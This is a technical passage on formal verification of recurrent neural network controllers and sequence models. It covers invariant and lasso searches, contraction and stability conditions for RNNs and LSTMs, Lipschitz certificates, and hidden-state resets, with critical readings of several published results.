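Finite paths follow the system for k steps. One run that leaves the safe region within k steps refutes an "always" property. An "eventually" property is true if every run reaches the goal within k steps, but checking k steps can't refute it, because a run may reach the goal at step k + 1.

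A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. It can repeat this loop for ever, so the property "eventually reaches the goal" is false. The hidden state must repeat along with the environment's state, or the controller might act differently the second time.

An invariant proves an "always" property if all its states are safe, and refutes an "eventually" property if none of its states meets the goal. The second condition is stricter than necessary, because it implies that every run misses the goal, when one such run would be enough to refute the property.

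Fast interval or linear bounds can help to find invariants, since a box that is larger than necessary still gives a valid proof if it is safe. They can't help to find lassos, because a loop found in the box may pass through extra states that no run reaches.

### The printed rule for lassos

A lasso search can miss a failure if the state never repeats. For example, a state that starts at 1 and halves at every step never reaches 0, but it never repeats either. The version that Hosseini and colleagues print can also report a failure that doesn't exist.

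The paper correctly defines a lasso as one run that visits the same state twice, but its algorithm tests a weaker condition. For each step, the algorithm computes the set of states that runs can reach without having met the goal, and it returns "false" as soon as the sets for two different steps share a state.

Suppose the starting states are 0 and 1, the update is x → x + 1 and the goal is x ≥ 3. The set at step 0 is {0, 1} and the set at step 1 is {1, 2}. Both contain 1, so the algorithm reports that some run never reaches the goal. But the only runs are 0, 1, 2, 3, … and 1, 2, 3, …, and both reach 3 without repeating a state. The state 1 belongs to one run at step 0 and to the other at step 1. The paper's correctness argument relies on the incorrect assumption that a shared state comes from a single run. The full version, dated March 2025, contains the same algorithm.

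The MILP encoding already has separate variables for every step of one run, so the verifier can fix this by requiring the variables at step t to equal those at an earlier step, which makes any solution a real loop.

The pendulum experiment relied on lasso search for its refutations. The pendulum started in an uncertain position and eventually had to swing up to within a given distance of upright. The experiment tested each of three controllers at four distances, with a maximum depth of 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 cases, and verification ran out of time on three of the four cases for the controller with two recurrent layers. It is unclear from the published algorithm whether the program used the correct test, so a refutation from this experiment needs a check that a single run actually repeats.

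### Growing and shrinking a set

Hosseini and Lomuscio introduced the first method for proving "always" properties of recurrent controllers in 2023. The method uses the required condition itself as the candidate invariant. It collects every action the network could take while the condition holds, then checks that none of these actions can make the environment violate the condition in one step.

This is sound, but many true properties fail the check. Suppose the condition is that the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre. A cart at 0.99 that is moving outwards quickly meets the condition now and breaks it at the next step. The controller may never let the cart reach that speed there, but the check still has to include this case because the condition doesn't limit speed.

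The 2025 method uses two searches to look for a better set. The first starts from the initial states and adds the states that runs can reach after one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the collected set is the smallest invariant. The second starts from every possible state and computes where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on. These sets shrink, and if one of them lies entirely in the safe region and the first few steps from the initial states are also safe, the property holds for ever.

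Each search can succeed where the other fails. The growing search never ends for the earlier running total, which halves at each step and then adds an input of at most 3. If the total can't exceed 100 for some physical reason and the property is that it never exceeds 10, the shrinking search gives upper limits of 100, 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.9 and 8.9, and succeeds after five steps.

Suppose a state starts at 1 and changes sign at every step. Its possible values range from −10 to 10, and the property is that it stays between −2 and 2. The growing search finds 1, then −1, then nothing new. The shrinking search can't prove the property, because changing the sign of every number from −10 to 10 gives the same set.

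*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2024) also uses invariants to prove safety for ever, but its controllers have no memory, so the invariants don't need to include a hidden state.

### The cart-pole results

The cart started in the centre with the pole upright. The property required the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle to stay at or below a limit, at every step. As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that falls the other way satisfies that part of it. Hosseini and colleagues searched to a depth of nine steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds:

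| Recurrent units | π/40 (4.5°) | π/30 (6°) | π/20 (9°) | π/10 (18°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | false, 2.7 s | false, 2.3 s | false, 2.0 s | false, 2.3 s |
| 32 | true, 41.3 s (growing) | timeout | no invariant, 7,571 s | timeout |
| 16 + 16 | true, 9.8 s (shrinking) | true, 5.3 s (shrinking) | true, 9.3 s (shrinking) | true, 11.7 s (growing) |

A pole that always stays within 4.5 degrees (π/40) also stays within 18, so a proof for the tightest limit covers the other three. If the π/40 proof for the 32-unit controller is correct, it also settles the two cases that timed out for that controller.

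The entry for that controller at π/20 doesn't fit with this. The search stopped early, at depth 8, without an invariant, which under the printed procedure means that the verifier found a violation. But a violation at π/20 would also be a violation at π/40.

The timeouts are puzzling too, because the growing search computes the same sets whatever the angle limit is and uses the limit only to check whether they are safe. At π/40 it found an invariant at depth 3 in 41 seconds, so it should have found the same one for the looser limits.

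The two-layer controller has a similar difficulty. Its three shrinking proofs stopped at depth 1, where the printed procedure tests the set of all possible states. That set can't pass, because the cart's position can be anything from −4.8 to 4.8 and the limit is 1. The program must have used a different procedure or a smaller set of states, and the proofs may still be valid for whatever it used.

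The 16-unit controller failed at step 1 or 2. Under the usual cart-pole physics, a pole that starts upright and at rest takes about six steps to tip past π/40, even if every push is in the same direction. These violations therefore depend on the starting speeds, which Hosseini and colleagues don't give, or on how they approximated the physics.

### Ten steps of a lunar lander

For bounded properties, the question is mainly one of speed. Hosseini and colleagues compared their method with the 2023 encoding and with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool from the pendulum experiment. The property was that a simulated lunar lander, blown about by an unpredictable wind, is tilted by less than a given angle after t steps. The controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The table gives the range of times in seconds over three angles:

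| Step | RNSVerify | 2023 encoding | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timeout | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The large speedup came in 2023, from an encoding that no longer needs a new copy of the network for every action. At step 5, the 2023 method was about 100 times as fast as RNSVerify. The 2025 method keeps this encoding but first computes bounds on every ReLU's input, so that only ReLUs whose state is still uncertain need a binary variable.

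The new method was 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as the 2023 encoding from step 4 to step 8, and 3.5 to 4.1 times as fast at step 10. It was more than ten times as fast only in the early cases that the bounds could settle without the solver. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up at the later steps as around an order of magnitude, which is more than their figures show.

They also tested nested properties on two and four agents that move towards landmarks, and here the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. One property was that the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and the other was that it keeps returning to one. According to the printed formulas, the first property was true and the second false. This is impossible, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the second property. The labels were probably swapped, since the properties appear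 in the opposite order in the text.

Proving that a property holds for ever need not take more computation than proving it for ten steps. An invariant set that closes at depth 3 requires only three steps of computation and one test of whether anything new has appeared. But nobody can say in advance whether the set will close.

### When the physics is approximate

Hosseini and colleagues replaced the physics of the cart-pole, pendulum and lunar lander simulations with piecewise-linear approximations. They note that these can be made arbitrarily precise, but they report no error bound for the ones they used, so their results are about the approximate systems.

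Approximation error matters little for a refutation, because anyone can replay the counterexample in the original simulator and see whether the pole falls. A proof can't be checked this way. A small error at each step may do no harm over ten steps, but even a tiny one can make a proof about an unlimited run worthless. Suppose a cart drifts by 0.001 units per step and the approximation omits the drift. A cart that starts at 0 then stays at 0 in the approximation, so a verifier would prove that its position never exceeds 1. The real cart passes 1 after 1,000 steps.

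Errors are a particular problem in the cart-pole task because the controller has only two actions. If it pushes left at one angle and right at a slightly larger one, a tiny error in the angle can reverse the push, and the real and approximate runs then diverge quickly.

A verifier can allow for the error if the approximate next state is proven to be within δ of the true one. It lets the environment move to any state within δ of the approximation, so the true next state is always among the possibilities. An invariant of this looser system is therefore also an invariant of the original simulation. The framework of Hosseini and colleagues could express this, because it already allows environments that respond to an action in several ways. The looser system has a larger set of states. For the drifting cart, with δ = 0.001, the growing search would keep adding states and never close, which is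 the correct outcome because the property is false.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) object that verifiers for recurrent controllers depend on such models of the environment and often give only a yes or a no. They argue that exact worst-case verification takes too much computation, and instead estimate how often a controller goes wrong. For a given observation, they sample hidden states, use a trained classifier to discard those that the controller's past could not have produced, and count how many of the rest lead to a bad action. Their hardness theorem concerns measuring the share of bad states exactly, which is harder than proving that it is zero.

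By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate a proportion to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. Such an estimate can distinguish a controller that fails often from one that fails rarely, but it can't show that a property always holds. A controller with an independent 0.1% chance of a bad action at each step has a 63% chance of at least one bad action in 1,000 steps, which is 20 seconds of balancing a pole.

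## When the network forgets: what truncation and convergence guarantees establish

An invariant covers sequences of every length, but the search for one may never end. When a network gradually forgets, inputs from long ago have almost no effect on the current hidden state. If a verifier can quantify how fast the network forgets, it may be able to extend a proof for a fixed number of steps to sequences of any length without an invariant.

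### Two bounds from one inequality

Let φ(h, x) be the hidden state that follows h when the input is x. The network contracts if there is a fixed λ below 1 such that

‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖ for all h, h′ and x.

In other words, one step with the same input brings any two hidden states closer by at least the factor λ. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call such a network stable. (For an LSTM, h here stands for the hidden state and the cell state together.)

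Suppose the network runs twice on the same inputs, starting from different hidden states. Each step multiplies the distance between the two runs' hidden states by at most λ < 1, so after k steps the distance is at most λ^k times the original. If no hidden state has a norm above R and one of the runs starts at zero, the distance after k steps is at most λ^k R.

Now suppose both runs start from the same state, but one reads clean inputs and the other reads inputs that differ by up to ε at every step. Let B be the sensitivity to one input, so that a change of ε moves the next state by at most Bε. If d_t is the distance between the runs at step t, then

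d_t ≤ λd_{t−1} + Bε.

The interval width of a single linear unit follows this same recursion, so if d_0 = 0, the distance never exceeds Bε/(1 − λ).

This gives a simple certificate. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin, meaning that moving the hidden state by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. If the clean margin is above LBε/(1 − λ) at every step, no allowed perturbation can ever change the class. With L = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the clean margin has to exceed 0.2 at λ = 0.9 and 2 at λ = 0.99.

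### From a window to a stream

That certificate is based on the worst case at every step, so it is often too loose to use. With the bound λ^k R, we can use a bounded verifier instead. Miller and Hardt's truncated model keeps only the last k inputs and starts the network from zero. Its hidden state is within λ^k R of the state after the full history, so its margin is within Lλ^k R of the full margin. If a verifier proves that the margin exceeds Lλ^k R for every allowed window of k steps started at zero, the margin is positive after every longer history too.

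The window needed depends heavily on λ. For R = 10 and an error of at most 0.01 in the hidden state, the lengths are:

| λ | Window length k |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 |

In practice R also tends to grow with λ. Miller and Hardt prove that R is at most BX/(1 − λ) if the inputs have norm at most X and a zero input leaves a zero state at zero. With BX = 1, this bound is 10 at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. Using R = 100 lengthens the second window from 688 steps to 917.

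These are long windows for the verifiers described so far. Many experiments on plain networks stopped at 20 steps, and a 20-step window achieves an error of 0.01 with R = 10 only if λ is about 0.7 or less. Many LSTM experiments used seven frames, for which λ would have to be at most 0.37. A user can accept a larger error, but at λ = 0.9 a 20-step window leaves an error of 1.2 in the hidden state, and the certified margin has to be large enough to allow for it.

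The argument also requires R to bound the hidden state under perturbed inputs as well as clean ones. Histories shorter than k need their own certificates, which an every-step certificate for length k supplies. Most importantly, the windows must cover every clean input that the stream can contain. Certificates for recorded windows cover a new window only if it lies within ε of one of them. The verifier can use a fixed input range instead, as for any stream, but that range is a much larger set than a small ball around one recording.

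### A leaky unit with an alarm

One linear unit is enough to separate contraction from robustness. Let h_t = λh_{t−1} + x_t, starting from 0. Every clean input is 0, each input may change by up to 0.01, and an alarm sounds if h_t goes above 1. The property is that the alarm stays silent. The worst perturbation adds 0.01 at every step, which gives these values:

| λ | Highest h at step 50 | Highest h at step 100 | Limit | First possible alarm |
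|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none | step 101 |
| 0.995 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 2 | step 139 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1 | never |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.2 | never |

At λ = 1, the property holds for 100 steps and fails at step 101, so a certificate for 100 steps is correct and no verifier could certify a longer horizon. A bounded certificate therefore does not show how close the first failure is.

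At λ = 0.995, the unit contracts, but the alarm can still sound. Contraction makes two runs on the same inputs converge, while robustness depends on how far apart runs on different inputs can end up, which here is almost 2. A proof of convergence therefore doesn't show whether a network is robust. That also requires computing Bε/(1 − λ) and comparing it with the margin. In this example, the alarm can sound only when λ is above 0.99, because at 0.99 the state approaches 1 without reaching it.

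A network can also be robust without contracting. In the earlier network whose output z is always 0, the states 1 and 2 would stay 1 apart forever if both inputs were 0, so the network doesn't contract. But a run that starts at 0 never leaves 0.

Some tasks rule out contraction. The decision networks that Zhang and colleagues verified must hold a choice of left or right after the evidence ends. If two runs reach opposite choices and then receive the same input, a contracting network brings their states together, and one of the choices is lost.

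A network that contracts on its own may not contract in a control loop, because its outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a unit with h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + x_t contracts by half at every step. But if the environment returns x_t = 0.6h_{t−1}, the loop follows h_t = 1.1h_{t−1}, and any difference between two runs grows. A convergence guarantee therefore has to show that the whole loop contracts. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives a convex condition, which standard solvers can check, for choosing a feedback controller that makes the loop settle exponentially.

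### Checking that a network contracts

For a plain network with ReLU or tanh units, the simplest test is whether the spectral norm of W_h is below 1. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The activations have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never increase the distance between two vectors.

Whether a network contracts can depend on the norm used to measure distance. The earlier rotating network, with updates 0.6(u + v) and 0.6(v − u), multiplies Euclidean distances by about 0.85 at every step, so it contracts in that norm. If distance is instead the larger of the two absolute coordinate differences, the same step can multiply it by 1.2.

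A network may also forget without passing the test in any of the usual norms. Suppose that, apart from the inputs, the new u is 0.5u + 2v and the new v is 0.5v. If two runs start with the same u and differ by 1 in v, they differ in u by 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.63 over the next five steps. The difference eventually fades, but it grows first, and the spectral norm is 2.1. But if we weight differences in v ten times as heavily as differences in u, every step reduces the distance to at most 0.61 of its previous value.

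*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) gives both kinds of test for echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed. It describes the plain norm test as conservative and gives a matrix inequality that can be used to search for suitable weights on the units. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) defines contraction in a way that lets two runs on the same inputs move apart at first. After t steps, the distance between them must be at most κα^t times their original distance, where α is below 1 and κ is an overshoot factor of at least 1. The margin required of a k-step window then becomes Lκα^k R. Two contracting systems connected in series still contract, so a verifier can check stacked layers one at a time.

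### Stability conditions for LSTMs

For an LSTM, any such condition must keep the forget gate away from 1, which also bounds the cell state. Much of the research comes from control engineering, where the usual property is input-to-state stability (ISS). A network is ISS if the size of its state is at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting state and fades with time, and one that depends on the size of the inputs. For LSTMs, the sum also includes a term for one of the biases.

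Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, proved a condition that requires only the trained weights. Let f, i and o be upper bounds on the forget, input and output gates, and let U be the matrix that carries the hidden state into the cell gate. The LSTM is ISS if

(1 + o)f < 1 and (1 + o)i‖U‖ < 1.

The method never computes a value of o below ½, so f must be less than ⅔. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) replaces both inequalities with one, f + i‖U‖ < 1. For a single unit with f = 0.7, i = o = 0.6 and U = 0.4, the 2019 condition fails because 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, but the 2025 condition holds because 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94. The starting state's effect on the bound is also multiplied by 0.94 at each step. The newer condition allows the cell state to fade slowly, but only if the hidden state has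 little influence on it. For example, when f = 0.99, ‖U‖ must be below 0.02.

Input-to-state stability (ISS) does not guarantee that a network forgets its starting state. Consider a unit with h_t = x_t tanh(3h_{t−1}) and inputs between −1 and 1. Its state is never larger in magnitude than its latest input, so it is ISS. But if every input is 1, a run that starts at 0.1 settles near 0.995, and one that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.995. Bonassi and colleagues write that ISS makes the effect of the starting state vanish, but their definition guarantees this only for the bound on the state's size, not for the state itself.

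The window argument needs the incremental version of the property, which limits the distance between two runs. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) shows that a multilayer LSTM has the incremental version if each layer satisfies a known condition. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021), a survey, lists conditions for both versions for four types of network, including LSTMs and GRUs.

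Miller and Hardt prove contraction for LSTMs by limiting the weights. In their experiments, the absolute values of the weights from the hidden state to any forget gate sum to at most 0.128, and those of the weights from the inputs sum to at most 0.25. Each input is at most 0.75 in absolute value, and the bias is at most 0.25. The forget gate's pre-activation therefore can't exceed 0.128 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 ≈ 0.57, so the gate can't exceed 0.64. After ten steps, the forget gates let through at most about 1% of an old cell value.

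The proof guarantees a far slower rate. With every weight at its limit, its inequalities give a contraction factor of about 0.997, so the window for an error of 0.01 is about 1,900 steps. Much of this length comes from combining the cell state and the hidden state into a single distance. If we use the same inequalities but keep the two distances separate, the long-run factor falls to 0.94 and the window to 83 steps.

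*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distances separate and also tightens the bounds on the state. A hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. This limits the gates, which limits the cell state, which limits the hidden state to a narrower range. The calculation can then be repeated from that range. In a one-unit LSTM where every gate's pre-activation is at most 0.5 plus half the hidden state's bound, the limit on the cell state falls from 2.07 to 1.63 and then to 1.55 over the first three rounds. For 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 further rounds lowered the long-run factor by 32% on average, and a lower factor guarantees faster convergence. All 20 networks then had a factor below 1, which is the test for incremental stability.

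Earlier conditions guaranteed that an LSTM would recover from a disturbance, but not how soon. The new bound limits the recovery time, which is the number of steps after a disturbance ends until the output is back within a given distance of the undisturbed output. This bound depends only on the weights, so it holds for any disturbance within the allowed input range.

A stability proof doesn't necessarily give a useful bound on a network's outputs. Bonassi and colleagues trained a five-cell LSTM to imitate a chemical reactor that neutralises acid, and enforced their condition for ISS during training. ISS implies a bound on the network's outputs, but they warn that it may be too conservative. They instead ran 2,964 random scenarios of 2,000 steps, enough to conclude with 99.9999% confidence that at most 1% of such scenarios exceed the largest output observed. This guarantee is statistical and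 covers only one distribution of inputs over 2,000 steps, so the safety check still has a bounded horizon despite the stability proof.

### What stability costs in accuracy

Miller and Hardt trained ordinary networks on four tasks, then retrained them with stability enforced after every update:

| Task and measure | Plain, ordinary | Plain, stable | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
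| Bach chorales, error (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits each (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Plain networks performed almost as well when made stable, but LSTMs did considerably worse on language. The stable LSTM was 18% worse on word-level tasks and no better than a stable plain network on character-level ones. An LSTM's advantage on such tasks presumably comes partly from the long memory that the stability condition removes.

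De Carli and colleagues found the opposite for an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. Their three-layer LSTM, which predicted 12 temperatures, fitted the test data better with a penalty for instability than without one. An oven settles by itself, so a model that has to settle suits it better than it suits a language.

The two comparisons are also biased in opposite directions. Miller and Hardt chose the network sizes and learning rates that worked best for the ordinary networks and reused them for the stable ones. De Carli and colleagues chose theirs for the stable networks and reused them for the ordinary ones, and they compared the two in a single experiment. In both studies, the tuned version did better where there was a difference, except in the case of the plain network for predicting words.

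Yoshihara and colleagues varied the strength of the requirement. On a simulated system of two water tanks, pushing the LSTM towards faster recovery increased its prediction error. They expect this loss of accuracy to become a significant problem in tasks that depend on long memory.

Networks may also forget without being forced to. Miller and Hardt searched their ordinary language models for pairs of hidden states that stay apart on inputs from the training data. Even the worst pairs they found moved closer together over blocks of about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026) report that GRUs trained to estimate the state of a physical system became contracting without any constraint in training. These results are encouraging, but a search over pairs can miss the worst one, just as an adversarial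 attack can miss the worst input, so the λ it finds can't be used in a certificate.

### Networks that contract by design

Training can enforce a condition through a penalty, which may not be fully effective, or through a correction after each update. A third option is to write the weights as a function of other numbers, using a function that gives a stable network whatever those numbers are. For a single weight, (1 − y²)/(1 + y²) works because it lies between −1 and 1 for every y, so training can adjust y freely.

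Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, built a class of networks on this principle. Every member contracts, and the designer can set a Lipschitz bound in advance. The class includes all stable linear systems and all feed-forward networks. The units can depend on one another within a step, so the network has to solve an equation to find their values. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) explains that one matrix inequality guarantees both that the equation has a solution and that the network contracts.

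Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, apply a matrix version of the same formula to state-space layers, in which the state update is linear and the activation acts only on the output. They bound the sensitivity of the whole stack of layers, because multiplying separate bounds for the layers usually gives a much larger number than necessary. One of their tests was to imitate the leaky unit from above, followed by a tanh, over 100 steps. Such a unit amplifies inputs by up to 1/(1 − λ), so they set the Lipschitz bound at 10 to allow for λ = 0.9. The comparison was with convolutional networks that have a similar guarantee but see only a limited number of past inputs:

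| λ | Amplification | Error, state-space | Error, best convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0006 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0031 | 0.43 |

Limited memory can't fully explain this gap, because the convolutional networks did badly even at λ = 0.1, where 90% of an input's effect disappears at each step. The state-space network took about ten times as long to train (100 minutes against 10) and to run. Yoshino and colleagues leave larger tasks to future work. Their guarantee assumes that the state starts at zero.

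### Lipschitz certificates for trained networks

Contraction by design is no help with a network that somebody has already trained. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute an upper bound on the sensitivity of such a network over N steps. They unroll it and use one fact about each activation, which is that its output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more than its input does. If v is the input to a tanh and y the output, then for any two runs

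Δy(Δv − Δy) ≥ 0.

For a single tanh, the goal is to find the smallest ρ such that Δy² ≤ ρΔv². By the inequality above, ΔvΔy − Δy² is never negative, so adding twice this quantity to Δy² cannot decrease it. The sum, 2ΔvΔy − Δy², is at most Δv², because Δv² minus the sum is (Δv − Δy)². So ρ = 1 works, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A whole network has one such inequality for every unit at every step. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, finds the multiples of these inequalities that prove the smallest ρ.

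The team tested 100 plain networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For one step, the certified bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a gradient search could find. The gap widened with sequence length, then levelled off at about 30% for sequences of up to 100 steps. The bound loosened much less than interval bounds do, but these networks were trained to keep the norm of W_h below 1. Ten million random samples gave a much lower estimate of the largest sensitivity than the gradient search did, especially for long sequences. Restricting the inputs to their normal range improved the certified bound by only 1.1%.

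The certificate measures the total ℓ2 change to the inputs and initial state, as does the bound of Yoshino and colleagues. Over N steps, a change of ε per step can add up to √N × ε, so the guarantee weakens with length even when the Lipschitz constant doesn't grow. For the leaky unit with λ = 0.95, the exact constant levels off at 3.2. With changes of 0.01 per step, the resulting bound on the state passes the alarm level of 1 just after step 975, although the state can never exceed 0.2. Contraction limits this growth because only the last k changes then need the Lipschitz certificate, and their total is at most √k × ε. Earlier changes and the initial state add at most a small term proportional to λ^k.

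This kind of certificate covers only the last output, so the program has to run once for each length from 1 to N to cover every step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer found the highest sensitivities for the shortest sequences, because an error in the initial state has had no time to fade. They point out that this matters for controllers that restart their network often.

### Resetting the state

The simplest way to make a k-step certificate cover a running system is to reset the hidden state to its starting value every k steps. The system's run is then a series of separate runs of at most k steps, and an every-step certificate for length k covers all of them if it covers the inputs they can contain. This works even if the network doesn't contract, and it doesn't require finding λ.

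Resets make the network forget earlier inputs, so it can miss a slow leak. With λ = 1, the leaky unit is a running total, and a reset every 100 steps keeps perturbations of 0.01 from ever setting off the alarm. A real leak that adds 0.005 at every step would set off the alarm after about 200 steps without resets, but with them the total never exceeds 0.5 and the alarm stays silent.

Outputs soon after a reset may also be poor. Hamelbeck and Schiffer left the first 25 steps of each sequence out of the training error so that their networks would not learn from the start-up phase. If such a network restarted every 66 steps, it would spend 38% of its time in a phase it was not trained on.

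A sliding window avoids the sudden loss of context. At every step, the system starts from zero and reruns the network on the last k inputs. This is Miller and Hardt's truncated model, so a k-step certificate applies directly, with no error term. Each output takes k updates instead of one. Miller and Hardt found that even ordinary networks for language and music gained little from windows beyond a moderate length, though this concerns average accuracy, not the worst case. As a compromise that takes less computation, the system can run two copies of the network, reset each every 2k steps, with the resets staggered by k steps, and always use the copy that has run longer. This takes twice the computation of running one copy, and after the first k steps every output is based on at least k inputs, but the certificate has to cover all lengths up to 2k.

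Controllers need more care, because a reset clears the network's memory but doesn't change the state of the physical system. A pendulum that has begun to tip is still tipping when the controller restarts. The k-step proof must therefore hold from every position and speed that the system can have at the end of the previous block of k steps. If the proof also shows that each block ends within the set of starting conditions it assumed, that set is an invariant from one reset to the next, and the guarantee holds for any number of steps.
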